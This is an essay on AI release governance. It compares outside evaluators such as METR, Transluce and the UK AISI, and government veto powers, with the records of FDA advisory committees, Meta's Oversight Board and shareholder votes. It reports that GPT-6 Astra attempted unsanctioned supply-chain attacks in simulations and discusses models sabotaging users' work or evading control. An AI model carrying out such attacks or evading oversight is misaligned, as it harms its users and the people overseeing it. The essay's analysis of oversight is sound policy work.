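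Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has the shortest assignment. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week unpaid pilot starting in early December. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes all four agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge because they don't provide employee-level access.

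Under its terms, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of OpenAI's nonprofit, and it can take complaints about access or redactions there too. This may matter more than the access itself, because the SSC can halt a release, which Transluce can't, but has no known staff of its own to test models. If OpenAI made this arrangement permanent, the committee would no longer have to rely so heavily on reports from the people it oversees.

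### What companies changed after outside tests

The clearest changes made in response to outside testers are to methods and documents. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025, it ran its own experiments to find out how dangerous the model might become if somebody retrained it for biological or cyber attacks. It asked outside assessors, including METR, to criticise its methods, and changed the experiments in response. The system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards, recorded which recommendations OpenAI had adopted, and OpenAI gave reasons for rejecting the others.

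This resembles the American transport safety rule that the Secretary of Transportation must answer each recommendation in writing. The assessors were more likely than most to be heeded, because they were proposing improvements to an experiment rather than asking OpenAI to abandon the product.

Anthropic has rewritten risk reports after outside criticism. METR reviewed the February 11 version of a report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, and Anthropic sent it a revised version on March 3. METR (2026) then reviewed the revision and expected the public report to be changed to match. Anthropic also revised a report on AI-automated research in May after METR's criticism, according to METR (2026). A better report helps anyone who relies on it, but Claude Opus 4.6 already existed, and correcting the argument for its safety doesn't make the model safer.

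METR's criticism later that year was more serious. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report concluded that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. METR agreed in a review published on October 20, but attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk, according to 春夏冬. METR recommended that Anthropic test its whole monitoring system by attacking it, and publish four pieces of information it had redacted from the report.

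That review was written under older terms, which gave Anthropic a veto over publication and the right to redact any passage, but Anthropic used neither. This suggests that a company can tolerate harsh criticism even when it has the power to suppress it, although vetoing the review five days after promising evaluators more freedom would have been embarrassing.

The August report also covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the company's overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), published on November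 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

Five days later, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones, so it did not accept METR's point outright. METR's review may have prompted the announcement, or the company may have been about to make it anyway.

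Readers can't check METR's conclusion. In a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic made the redactions to avoid helping other developers speed up. On November 27, the chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. In reply, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the unredacted report. She accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

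Her reply shows how little a right to publish can achieve when the company controls the evidence. The redactions may have been justified, because a full account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could accelerate the race METR worries about. But the company could use the same argument to withhold the evidence from a legislature that might want to regulate it. A public body with secure premises and a legal right to see the evidence could check METR's work without making the evidence public.

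### A warning published after the launch

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within a government department, tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. It published the results on September 28, 25 days after OpenAI launched the model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attempted supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they trust, more often than its predecessors. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) gives the overall rate in its headline.

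AISI had another AI model simulate everything Astra did, so nothing real was at risk. It also turned off the filters OpenAI uses to block such activity, to learn what the model would attempt if nothing stopped it. The figure of nearly a third therefore doesn't measure how often customers faced such an attack. OpenAI could reasonably have decided that the filters made the model safe enough to release to a limited group.

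If OpenAI received these results before September 3, it went ahead with the release despite a warning. If it received them later, AISI finished too late to influence the first release. Either way, AISI couldn't have made OpenAI wait. Publishing the report still gave customers a reason to keep the filters on and limit what Astra could access. It also gave OpenAI's managers an outside measurement to compare with their own when they considered later versions, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company shelved at about the same time.

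AISI has continued to test OpenAI's models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1, describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weaknesses, which the institute uses to test whether a model can find its own way in. GPT-6.2 Astra was also on the market by that date.

### What governments can stop by law

The European Union has the broadest written powers over models sold in the West. Under its AI Act of 2024, the developer of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission when the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk." The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations poses this risk. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, but it doesn't need the Commission's permission to launch.

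The Commission's AI Office can ask for documents and demand access to a model, including its source code, to test it. If the tests give serious and substantiated reason for concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin enforcing these rules on August 2, 2026.

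The Act also connects warnings to these powers. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The alert doesn't itself restrict the model, but the Commission can respond by opening an evaluation, which may end with the model's withdrawal. The warning therefore goes to a body that can act on it and doesn't earn money from the model.

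Withdrawing a model comes too late if its weights are already public. The Act also exempts models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market, so the Commission has little power over a dangerous test inside a laboratory.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to issue a report when they release a new model, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, a stage the European Act largely leaves out. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. SB 53 does not let the state block a launch. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable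 risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

A million-dollar fine is small for a company that might lose a billion by delaying a launch. The threat of publicity and lawsuits probably does more to make developers comply. But a developer can release a high-risk model without breaking SB 53 if it reports the risk honestly and its framework permits the release.

Under Chinese rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, the company launches the service only after the authorities have accepted the filing, so they can block a launch by withholding acceptance. The rules don't apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public.

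The accompanying technical standard requires the developer to assemble at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first group and no more than 5 percent of the second. The limit on wrongful refusals is sensible, and few Western safety frameworks have one. But much of the standard concerns political content, such as material that could undermine state power, so the Chinese system is the clearest example of a government using a safety review to control what people can say.

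| Authority | Does a launch have to wait? | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | No | Yes, mainly after the model is on the market |
| California | No | No, but it can seek fines |
| China's Cyberspace Administration | Yes, for many public services | Yes, by not accepting the filing |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No |

The United States has no general law that requires a developer to get approval for a model. Several proposals would change this to different degrees. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar companies from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its current term on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

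In October 2026 Politico published draft legislation that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to The Next Web, the draft would also override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to revise that part after safety advocates complained. White told the Commons committee that Amodei had since published five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

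The requirement to show imminent risk would make the power very hard to use. In August, OpenAI paused work on Astra because it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. A government lawyer with the same evidence would have had to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, and the company could have answered that nobody was planning an attack and that its filters would probably stop one. When the evidence is incomplete, as it usually is before a launch, the outcome depends largely on who has the burden of proof. The draft puts that burden on the government, while the Chinese rules put it on the developer.

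### The interventions of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government stopped a model without any such law, using an export control directive to take Anthropic's Mythos offline. That month, OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 to some customers before others.

American export controls rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department administers most of them and can require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals in the United States. Congress designed the system to keep technology away from foreign rivals, so it is poorly suited to judging whether a model is safe for Americans. It can still work as a veto over domestic use, because a company that cannot reliably tell which users are foreign may have to switch a model off for everybody.

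The Act also exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary rules that let companies challenge a government agency in court. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, but it may have to obey in the meantime. The government can therefore act quickly, without first convincing anyone outside it. Anthropic's leaked draft, which includes a hearing before a judge, would give developers far more protection than they had in June.

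Taking a model offline is a form of veto that does more damage than staggering its release. Customers who have built the model into their products lose it without warning, and they may move to a competitor even if the government soon reverses its decision. With a staggered release, the first customers can work with the model while others wait, and the developer earns some revenue. Early use can also reveal serious faults, which the developer can then fix before millions of people have access.

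METR published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* dates the model's system card to July 9. The 13 days between these documents give a rough idea of how long the process took for GPT-5.6, though the stages themselves may have started and ended on other dates. OpenAI might also have released the model gradually even if the government had shown no interest.

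Both interventions are weak evidence about how a permanent public veto would work. The government had to adapt a trade law to one model and had no established procedure for the other. Companies could not prepare for tests they did not expect. A regular system would probably burden them less per case, but it would cover many more cases.

### The case for a public veto

Companies gain most of the benefit of an early launch and bear only part of the harm if it goes wrong. A developer that sincerely wants to be careful may still persuade itself that the remaining risk is acceptable, particularly when a rival is about to launch. In the publicly known release decisions of 2025 and 2026, OpenAI's management either agreed to wait or went ahead. An overseer outside the company is most useful when management doesn't agree to wait.

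Private evaluators can't fill this role. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. He also points out that some METR staff have close friends at AI companies and that METR shares a research centre with some laboratory employees. He argues that under the standards of financial auditing, METR would probably have to withdraw from the work. The October terms, which came a month after he wrote, strengthened METR's right to publish but did not give it a right to stay if Anthropic no longer wants it there.

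Another difficulty is that Anthropic pays directly for the evaluations by Accenture, a large consulting company. Each company expects to invest at least a billion dollars in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A consultant with that much at stake has a reason not to upset its client. METR is in a better position, having raised commitments of about 71 million dollars in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic would like a pooled fund or governments to pay evaluators in the long run, and aims to propose by December 15 how governments could help.

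Even an independent evaluator may have little influence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Apollo has an interest in being heeded, but it also admits that its own service could be nearly useless. A public authority that could act on the findings would give them that weight.

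### The case against it

Researchers haven't agreed on what regulators should test for. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on various tests, but training may have taught their models to do well on those tests. An official who had to approve or refuse a model on such evidence would be guessing. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face says that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare, and that testing a model alone can miss dangers created by the software around it.

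The lack of settled methods is a stronger argument against a general power to judge whether a model is "safe" than against a narrower power. AISI can already measure whether a model breaks into a simulated network. A government could write a rule about that result and only issue warnings about more speculative risks until the science improves. Companies don't have settled methods either, so leaving the decision to them would still mean relying on a guess, made by people who profit from the launch.

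Delay is easier to quantify. In the worked comparison, a veto was worth about $5.7 million more per release than a warning if stopping a harmful release saved $1 billion. That calculation included a cost only for releases that the overseer stopped, but a licensing system makes every release wait for review. If a month's wait costs a company $10 million, the delay cancels the veto's advantage after about 17 days. If stopping a harmful release saved only $200 million, the advantage would last less than two days.

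These numbers are invented, but they show that the length of the review can matter as much as its accuracy. Running the review alongside the company's own tests would avoid delaying most releases. AISI tested Astra before it came out, though it did not publish until later. A regulator could also let a launch proceed automatically if it had not objected by a deadline. It would then need enough staff to finish reviews in time, or its veto would have little effect.

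Political misuse is the most worrying objection, because accuracy doesn't prevent it. An administration that could stop any model might favour a company that supported it, or hold up a model that gave unwelcome answers about an election. A company that feared this might change its model without being asked, and the record would show no refusal. China's content rules show that the danger is real, and the weak court review of American export controls would make such an abuse hard to correct.

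Having a judge review each refusal makes it harder for officials to punish an enemy, but it also makes it slower to stop a dangerous model. A time-limited hold would be a reasonable compromise. The government could immediately stop a launch for, say, 14 days on one of a few published grounds, and would then have to convince a court to extend the hold. The court could require evidence of a serious risk, but not of an imminent catastrophe.

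AISI got to test Astra before release with the filters off, and Anthropic tells its employees to speak to METR as they would to colleagues. The last objection is that companies might be less open with testers if a bad result could block a launch. The chief executive in Adams and Ferreira's paper had the same reason to withhold information from a strict board. A law can compel a company to hand over documents and models, as the European Act does, but it can't easily make an engineer volunteer that something about a training run bothers her.

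This is a good reason to keep the testers separate from the judges, as OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce does on a small scale. METR or AISI could examine a model and send its full findings to an authority that had not taken part in the tests. Companies would still know that a bad report might have consequences, so they would remain somewhat cautious. But a company that became noticeably less open after such a law passed would give the authority a reason to look more closely, and under a law like the European one, the authority could insist on doing so.

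## Records from drug approval, content moderation and shareholder votes

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is unsure about a new drug, it can ask a committee of outside experts to review the evidence. The committee votes, usually in public, and then the agency decides. Researchers have compared hundreds of these votes with the FDA's decisions. Similar records exist for the advice that Meta gets from its Oversight Board and that company directors get from their shareholders.

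### How often the FDA follows its advisers

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined all 376 committee meetings that held a vote from 2008 through 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's recommendation 22 percent of the time. In three-quarters of those cases, the committee was in favour and the agency made a stricter decision.

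The committees voted yes much more often than no, so the FDA had more chances to be stricter than its advisers than to be more lenient. A raw count of disagreements therefore exaggerates its caution. *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (MedCity News, 2019) reports that the FDA was stricter after 23 percent of favourable votes and more lenient in 19 percent of cases, which appears to mean 19 percent of unfavourable votes. If so, the FDA followed about four in five unfavourable votes.

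The FDA disagreed more often with a divided committee than with a united one. Media coverage, statements by members of the public and advisers' conflicts of interest made no measurable difference. The FDA also disagreed more often over safety measures than over new approvals, and it was less likely to take such measures than its advisers were to recommend them.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's action matched 262 of 298 votes, or 88 percent. When the FDA departed from a committee's vote on a new drug, it was usually more lenient than the committee. By November 2022 it had approved 20 of the 60 new drugs that a committee had voted against, and had yet to approve 5 of the 147 that a committee had supported.

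Much of the difference between the two studies comes from how long the researchers waited before checking whether the FDA had approved a drug. One year after a vote against a new drug, the FDA had not approved it in 88 percent of cases. It approved some of these drugs later, sometimes after new evidence had appeared. Among the drugs that reached the market, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one.

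So an unfavourable vote often delayed approval for a long time. But the people who had raised the objections seldom got to judge whether the new evidence resolved them. The FDA eventually approved 26 drugs after a first vote against, and it asked the committee to vote again on only six of them.

The 88 percent figure probably overstates the committees' influence. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may have predicted what the FDA was going to do anyway, or that the agency may have set up the meeting to favour the decision it wanted. The FDA also chooses when to consult a committee, and it held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. *FDA’s use of adcomms prior to drug approval*, from RAPS, a professional association for regulatory staff, reports that 59 percent of the drugs approved in 2011 had gone to a committee first, compared with 6 percent in 2021.

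Advisory committee meetings are expensive, and the pandemic may have disrupted some of them. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, argues less charitably that the agency uses committees to gain public legitimacy and avoids reconvening them before a controversial reversal. Whatever the FDA's reasons, an agency that asks for advice only when it expects to agree will follow a high share of the advice it receives. An AI company that reports how often it followed its safety advisers should therefore also report how many releases it never showed them.

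Advice can also affect the conditions of an approval. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* covers disputes among the agency's staff between 2011 and 2015. Twelve of the disputes concerned whether to approve a drug at all. In 11 of those, the FDA approved the drug but required a plan to manage its risks or further studies after it went on sale. The FDA attaches such conditions to many drugs, so the dissent may not have been the reason for them.

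### Aducanumab

In the best-known recent case, the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after its advisory committee had voted against it. The manufacturer, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an early analysis suggested they would fail. After looking at further data, Biogen announced that one trial had shown a benefit at a high dose. In November 2020 the FDA asked the committee whether that trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

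The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 through accelerated approval, a route the committee had not considered. This route allows the agency to rely on a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The drug clearly reduced amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the FDA accepted this as sufficient. The agency could therefore argue that it had answered a different question from the one it had put to its advisers, but it did not reconvene them to consider the new question.

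Three members of the committee resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues, so the study's criticism of how the FDA uses its committees comes partly from someone whose advice the agency had rejected.

Citeline's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* attributes some of the outrage over the approval to the negative vote. Biogen had priced the drug at about $56,000 a year. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided to cover it only for patients in clinical studies. Sales were tiny, and Biogen gave up the drug in January 2024.

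Medicare assessed the evidence itself, but the committee's public vote probably made it easier for Medicare to refuse to pay. An AI company's advisers might gain influence in a similar way if their findings were available to large customers, insurers or data centre owners. That would require publishing the findings before the launch, which AI companies rarely allow.

### What the FDA's own veto costs

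Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence of safety was poor. She kept asking for more, and each time she judged the application incomplete, the 60-day period started again. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application a few months later.

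Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide but only about 17 in the United States. Some of the American mothers got the drug from doctors testing it for the company, because Kelsey's power covered sales but not testing. A veto over the release of an AI model likewise doesn't cover testing before release.

Congress strengthened the veto in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe, and to wait until the FDA approved it. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) tried to measure the law's effect on the number of new drugs. He used the size of the prescription market to explain how many new drugs companies had introduced each year before 1962. His model predicted about 40 a year for the rest of the decade, but the actual average was about 16.

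Peltzman also argued that the law had done little to improve the average quality of new drugs, so patients had lost good drugs along with bad ones. He estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their prescriptions.

Peltzman's critics objected that the number of new drugs had started to fall in the late 1950s, before the law changed. Chemists may have already made the easier discoveries, and the thalidomide disaster would have made companies and doctors more careful under any law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, tried to separate these causes by comparing the United States with Britain, which had not adopted a similar law. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British fall shows what would have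 happened anyway, stricter American regulation roughly doubled the research cost of each new drug. This supports Peltzman's claim that the law reduced the number of new drugs, but suggests that he blamed it for too much of the decline.

A simple count of new drugs also gives a slight variation on an old medicine the same weight as a breakthrough. Eight years of data can reveal very little about the value of preventing a disaster that happens once in several decades. This is a serious problem for using Peltzman's result against vetoes in AI, where the main argument for a veto concerns rare and very large harms.

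How strict the FDA should be depends on the disease. By convention, a drug trial allows a 2.5 percent chance that an ineffective drug will pass. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated the chance that would do the least harm overall, using data on how much each disease shortens and damages lives. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, it was between about 24 and 28 percent. For prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent. By this standard, the 2.5 percent convention is far too strict for pancreatic cancer drugs and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer drugs.

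A simplified version shows why. Suppose half of all drugs work, and that a trial gives each drug a score. The scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 around an average of 3 for drugs that work and 0 for those that don't. The FDA approves every drug that scores above some cutoff *c*. The best cutoff satisfies

*e*<sup>3*c* − 4.5</sup> = harm from approving a useless drug ÷ harm from rejecting a useful one.

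A cutoff of 1.96 lets through 2.5 percent of useless drugs. It is the best cutoff if approving a useless drug does about four times as much harm as rejecting a useful one. If rejecting a useful drug does 12 times as much harm as approving a useless one, the best cutoff is about 0.67, which lets through 25 percent of useless drugs.

The same reasoning applies to AI models. A reviewer should demand much stronger evidence of safety for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon than for a small update whose worst likely fault is flattering users.

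### An overseer with both powers

Meta must comply with its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, according to the Board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024). Meta does not have to follow the Board's recommendations about its general rules and only has to respond to them publicly within 60 days.

In 2023, the Oversight Board reviewed Meta's decision to leave up a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his political opponents with violence. Meta had left it up because it was newsworthy. The Board issued a binding ruling that the video had to come down, and Meta removed it. The Board also made a nonbinding recommendation to suspend Hun Sen's accounts for six months, which Meta refused.

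A ruling by Meta's Oversight Board usually decides what happens to one post. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) records 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions in 2024. The Board's recommendations can affect far more content. On its advice, Meta began labelling content that people had made or altered with AI. Users saw such content more than 360 million times on Facebook alone over 29 days in October 2024.

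The report also sorts the recommendations made since 2021 by what had become of them by August 18, 2025.

| Status | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done this or already did it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined, in some cases after studying feasibility | 46 | 15% |
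| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 | 8% |

The Oversight Board reports that 74 percent of its recommendations to Meta are implemented, in progress or described by Meta as work it already does. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* presented a similar combined figure, about 75 percent, as the share Meta had implemented. Published evidence shows at least partial implementation for only 34 percent.

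Meta's more recent figures are less useful because they don't include an overall rate of implementation. Turner (2026) writes in the company's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. In an appendix on the second half of that year, Meta marks 21 entries as complete and 49 as in progress.

Meta can mark a recommendation "complete" when it has stopped working on it without doing what the Board asked. After Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow what was spreading on its platforms, the Board wanted former users to get access to the replacement within three weeks. It asked for a list of those users and how long each had waited. Meta improved the application process, declined to hand over the list on privacy grounds, and marked the item complete. The Board had also asked for a survey in which at least 75 percent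 of researchers found the replacement adequate. Meta marked that complete too, and reported improvements to the tool but no survey.

Both sides have an interest in these figures, since the Board wants to show that it has influence and Meta wants to show that it listens. The Board's count is still more informative because it separates what Meta has proved from what Meta has only reported.

The limits of the Board's advisory power became obvious in January 2025, when Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech without first asking the Board for an opinion. The Board responded in April with individual rulings and 17 recommendations about the overhaul, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). By then the new rules had been in force for months. The Board later acknowledged its frustrations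 in a report on its first five years, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*.

Meta asked the Oversight Board for advice before expanding Community Notes, a programme in which users add context to misleading posts. The Board advised Meta to test carefully and warned against using the programme in places with repressive governments, political violence or high-risk elections. In September 2026 Meta announced tests in 16 Latin American countries. The Oversight Board (2026) welcomed the decision to test before expanding, but said that its warnings applied to some of those countries. It was still waiting for a report on how Meta would decide where to expand further.

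In this case Meta accepted advice about how to introduce its product more readily than advice about where to introduce it. That may be common, since changing a procedure costs less than giving up a market. Meta may have agreed to binding rulings on posts for the same reason. Losing a single post costs the company almost nothing, whereas a veto over its general rules could cost it a great deal. AI companies similarly let filters block individual answers but keep most of their boards advisory.

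### Majority votes that directors ignored

Shareholders of American companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting, for example to make directors stand for election every year. Nearly all of these proposals are advisory. *Board of Directors' Responsiveness to Shareholders* (Ertimur, Ferri and Stubben, 2010) covers 620 proposals about how companies are run that each won a majority of the votes cast at a meeting between 1997 and 2004. Boards implemented 31 percent of them at least partly within a year, and about half eventually.

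These shareholder votes are a harder test of advice than the FDA's record. An FDA official may have agreed with the committee all along, but the directors in this sample had nearly always opposed the proposal up to the day of the vote, so they had to change their position in public to follow the advice.

In 1997 boards implemented only 5 of 31 such proposals, or 16 percent. Bristol-Myers Squibb ignored the same request for six years in a row. By 2003, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, boards implemented 66 of 156, or 42 percent. The proposals were still non-binding, but investors had become more willing to campaign against directors who ignored them.

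Ertimur and colleagues found that pressure mattered most. Boards were more likely to act on a proposal if the majority was larger, if the proposer owned more shares, or if it came from a union or an institution such as a pension fund. Some evidence suggested that boards also followed other companies in their industry. The share of independent directors made no difference. That last finding is a warning for AI governance, which often relies on independent directors to take safety advice seriously.

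Outside directors who implemented a shareholder proposal that had won a majority vote were about one-fifth less likely to lose their seats the following year, and about one-fifth less likely to lose seats at other companies. The researchers cannot rule out that more capable directors were better both at handling shareholders and at keeping their jobs, but the result gives directors a personal reason to listen to shareholders.

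In *Does the Director Election System Matter?*, Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch (2013) studied companies that made it easier to vote directors out by requiring them to win a majority of votes. Previously, a director with no opponent could win with a single vote. Boards became more responsive to shareholders after the change, and share prices rose by about 1.5 percent around the meetings where shareholders voted on it.

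Even so, many boards ignore majority votes. The investor network PRI examined 78 shareholder proposals that won majority support in 2022. Companies said they had implemented or would implement about half, in full or in part. For 20 of the 78, PRI found no sign that the company had acted or would act.

A company can also adopt a proposal in a weaker form. *Managerial Response to Shareholder Empowerment* (2024) notes that managers can change a proposal's effect by adjusting the details and conditions. Meta did something similar when it marked the CrowdTangle recommendations complete.

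Directors have some reason to doubt a narrow result. *Freeriders and Underdogs* (2025) finds that few American shareholders vote unless they do so routinely. Those in the minority are more likely to vote, because those in the majority expect to win without voting. The paper estimates that the results of 14 percent of votes on American proposals do not reflect what most shareholders want.

### Why an advisory vote can be uninformative

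Levit and Malenko (2010), in *Non-binding Voting for Shareholder Proposals*, showed that when managers' and shareholders' interests are not closely aligned, the manager may learn nothing from an advisory vote, even if everyone takes part. Binding votes always convey some information.

Suppose nine shareholders have each formed a private impression of a proposal, good or bad. Each would want it adopted if at least five of the nine impressions were good. The manager dislikes the proposal and would adopt it only if at least seven were good. If everyone voted honestly, he would adopt the proposal if at least seven voted yes.

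A shareholder whose own impression is bad can change the outcome only if exactly six of the other eight vote yes. In that case six of the nine impressions are good, which is enough for her, so she should vote yes anyway. The others can reason the same way. If all nine vote yes whatever they think, the manager learns nothing from the count and ignores it.

If five yes votes were binding, she would have no reason to do this. Her vote would matter only if exactly four of the others voted yes. Counting her own bad impression, only four of the nine impressions would then be good, so she would not want the proposal to pass and would vote no.

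Something similar could happen in a release review if executives delayed a launch only when nearly every reviewer objected. A reviewer with mild doubts might decide that her objection would matter only if almost everyone else had found something wrong, and so object every time. Executives would soon learn to ignore her. Asking reviewers for their evidence as well as their votes would reduce this problem.

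The model includes an activist investor who can try to replace the manager. She makes the advisory vote more informative, but only if her interests differ substantially from those of the other shareholders. This is probably because a campaign is expensive. An activist who shared their interests exactly would start one only when the case was stronger than they require, so the manager could still demand too many votes. A more aggressive activist could force him to accept five votes. Levit and Malenko also found cases in which a non-binding vote conveys more information than a binding one.

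Directors evidently learn more from real shareholder votes than the model suggests. Ertimur and colleagues found that boards were more likely to implement a proposal with 70 percent support than one with 55 percent. Directors may learn from the count how good the proposal is, or only how much trouble they will face if they refuse it.

### When decision-makers heeded advice

| Advice | Followed | Did the decision-maker already object? |
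|---|---|---|
| FDA committees, 2008–2015 (Zhang and colleagues) | 78% | Usually unknown |
| FDA committees, 2010–2021 (Daval and colleagues) | 88% | Usually unknown |
| FDA committees' votes against new drugs, 2010–2021 (Daval and colleagues) | 88% after a year, 67% by late 2022 | Usually unknown |
| Oversight Board's recommendations, 2021–2025 | 34% at least partly, with published proof | Sometimes |
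| Shareholder majorities, 1997–2004 | 31% within a year, about 50% eventually | Nearly always |

The differences are large enough to change the case for a veto. In the earlier worked comparison, where each harmful release stopped saved 1 billion dollars, a veto was worth 15.0 million dollars per release. Advice would be worth 13.2 million if executives acted on 88 percent of all warnings, true or false, and 4.7 million if they acted on 31 percent.

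Publicity alone does not seem to get advice followed. The shareholder votes of 1997 were public, and boards ignored most of them. Media coverage made no measurable difference to whether the FDA followed advice. Publicity mattered for the drug aducanumab because Medicare could refuse to pay for it.

A duty to reply makes it harder to ignore advice silently. Meta has to answer the Oversight Board within 60 days, while PRI found no sign of action on about a quarter of the shareholder proposals it studied that won a majority. But Meta can still answer a different question from the one the Board asked. The Board has responded by attaching a test of completion to its recommendations. It also grades each reply on whether Meta has addressed every part of the recommendation, given a timetable and committed to action, according to its *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*.

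Repeated dealings help advisers as long as the decision-maker needs them. The FDA benefits from being able to cite its committees' support, and it would find experts harder to recruit if it usually ignored them. But it can also hold fewer committee meetings. Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust from which it cannot take the money back, but has so far promised funding only through 2028. A fixed rule about which decisions must go to advisers would protect them better than goodwill does.

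The evidence is strongest that advice is followed when the people giving it can make a credible threat. Boards implemented shareholder proposals that won a majority vote far more often once directors who ignored them risked losing their seats, although the scandals may also have changed some directors' minds about good governance. Most safety advisers at AI companies cannot make such a threat. At OpenAI, leadership can instead decline to reappoint members of the Safety Advisory Group.

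### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

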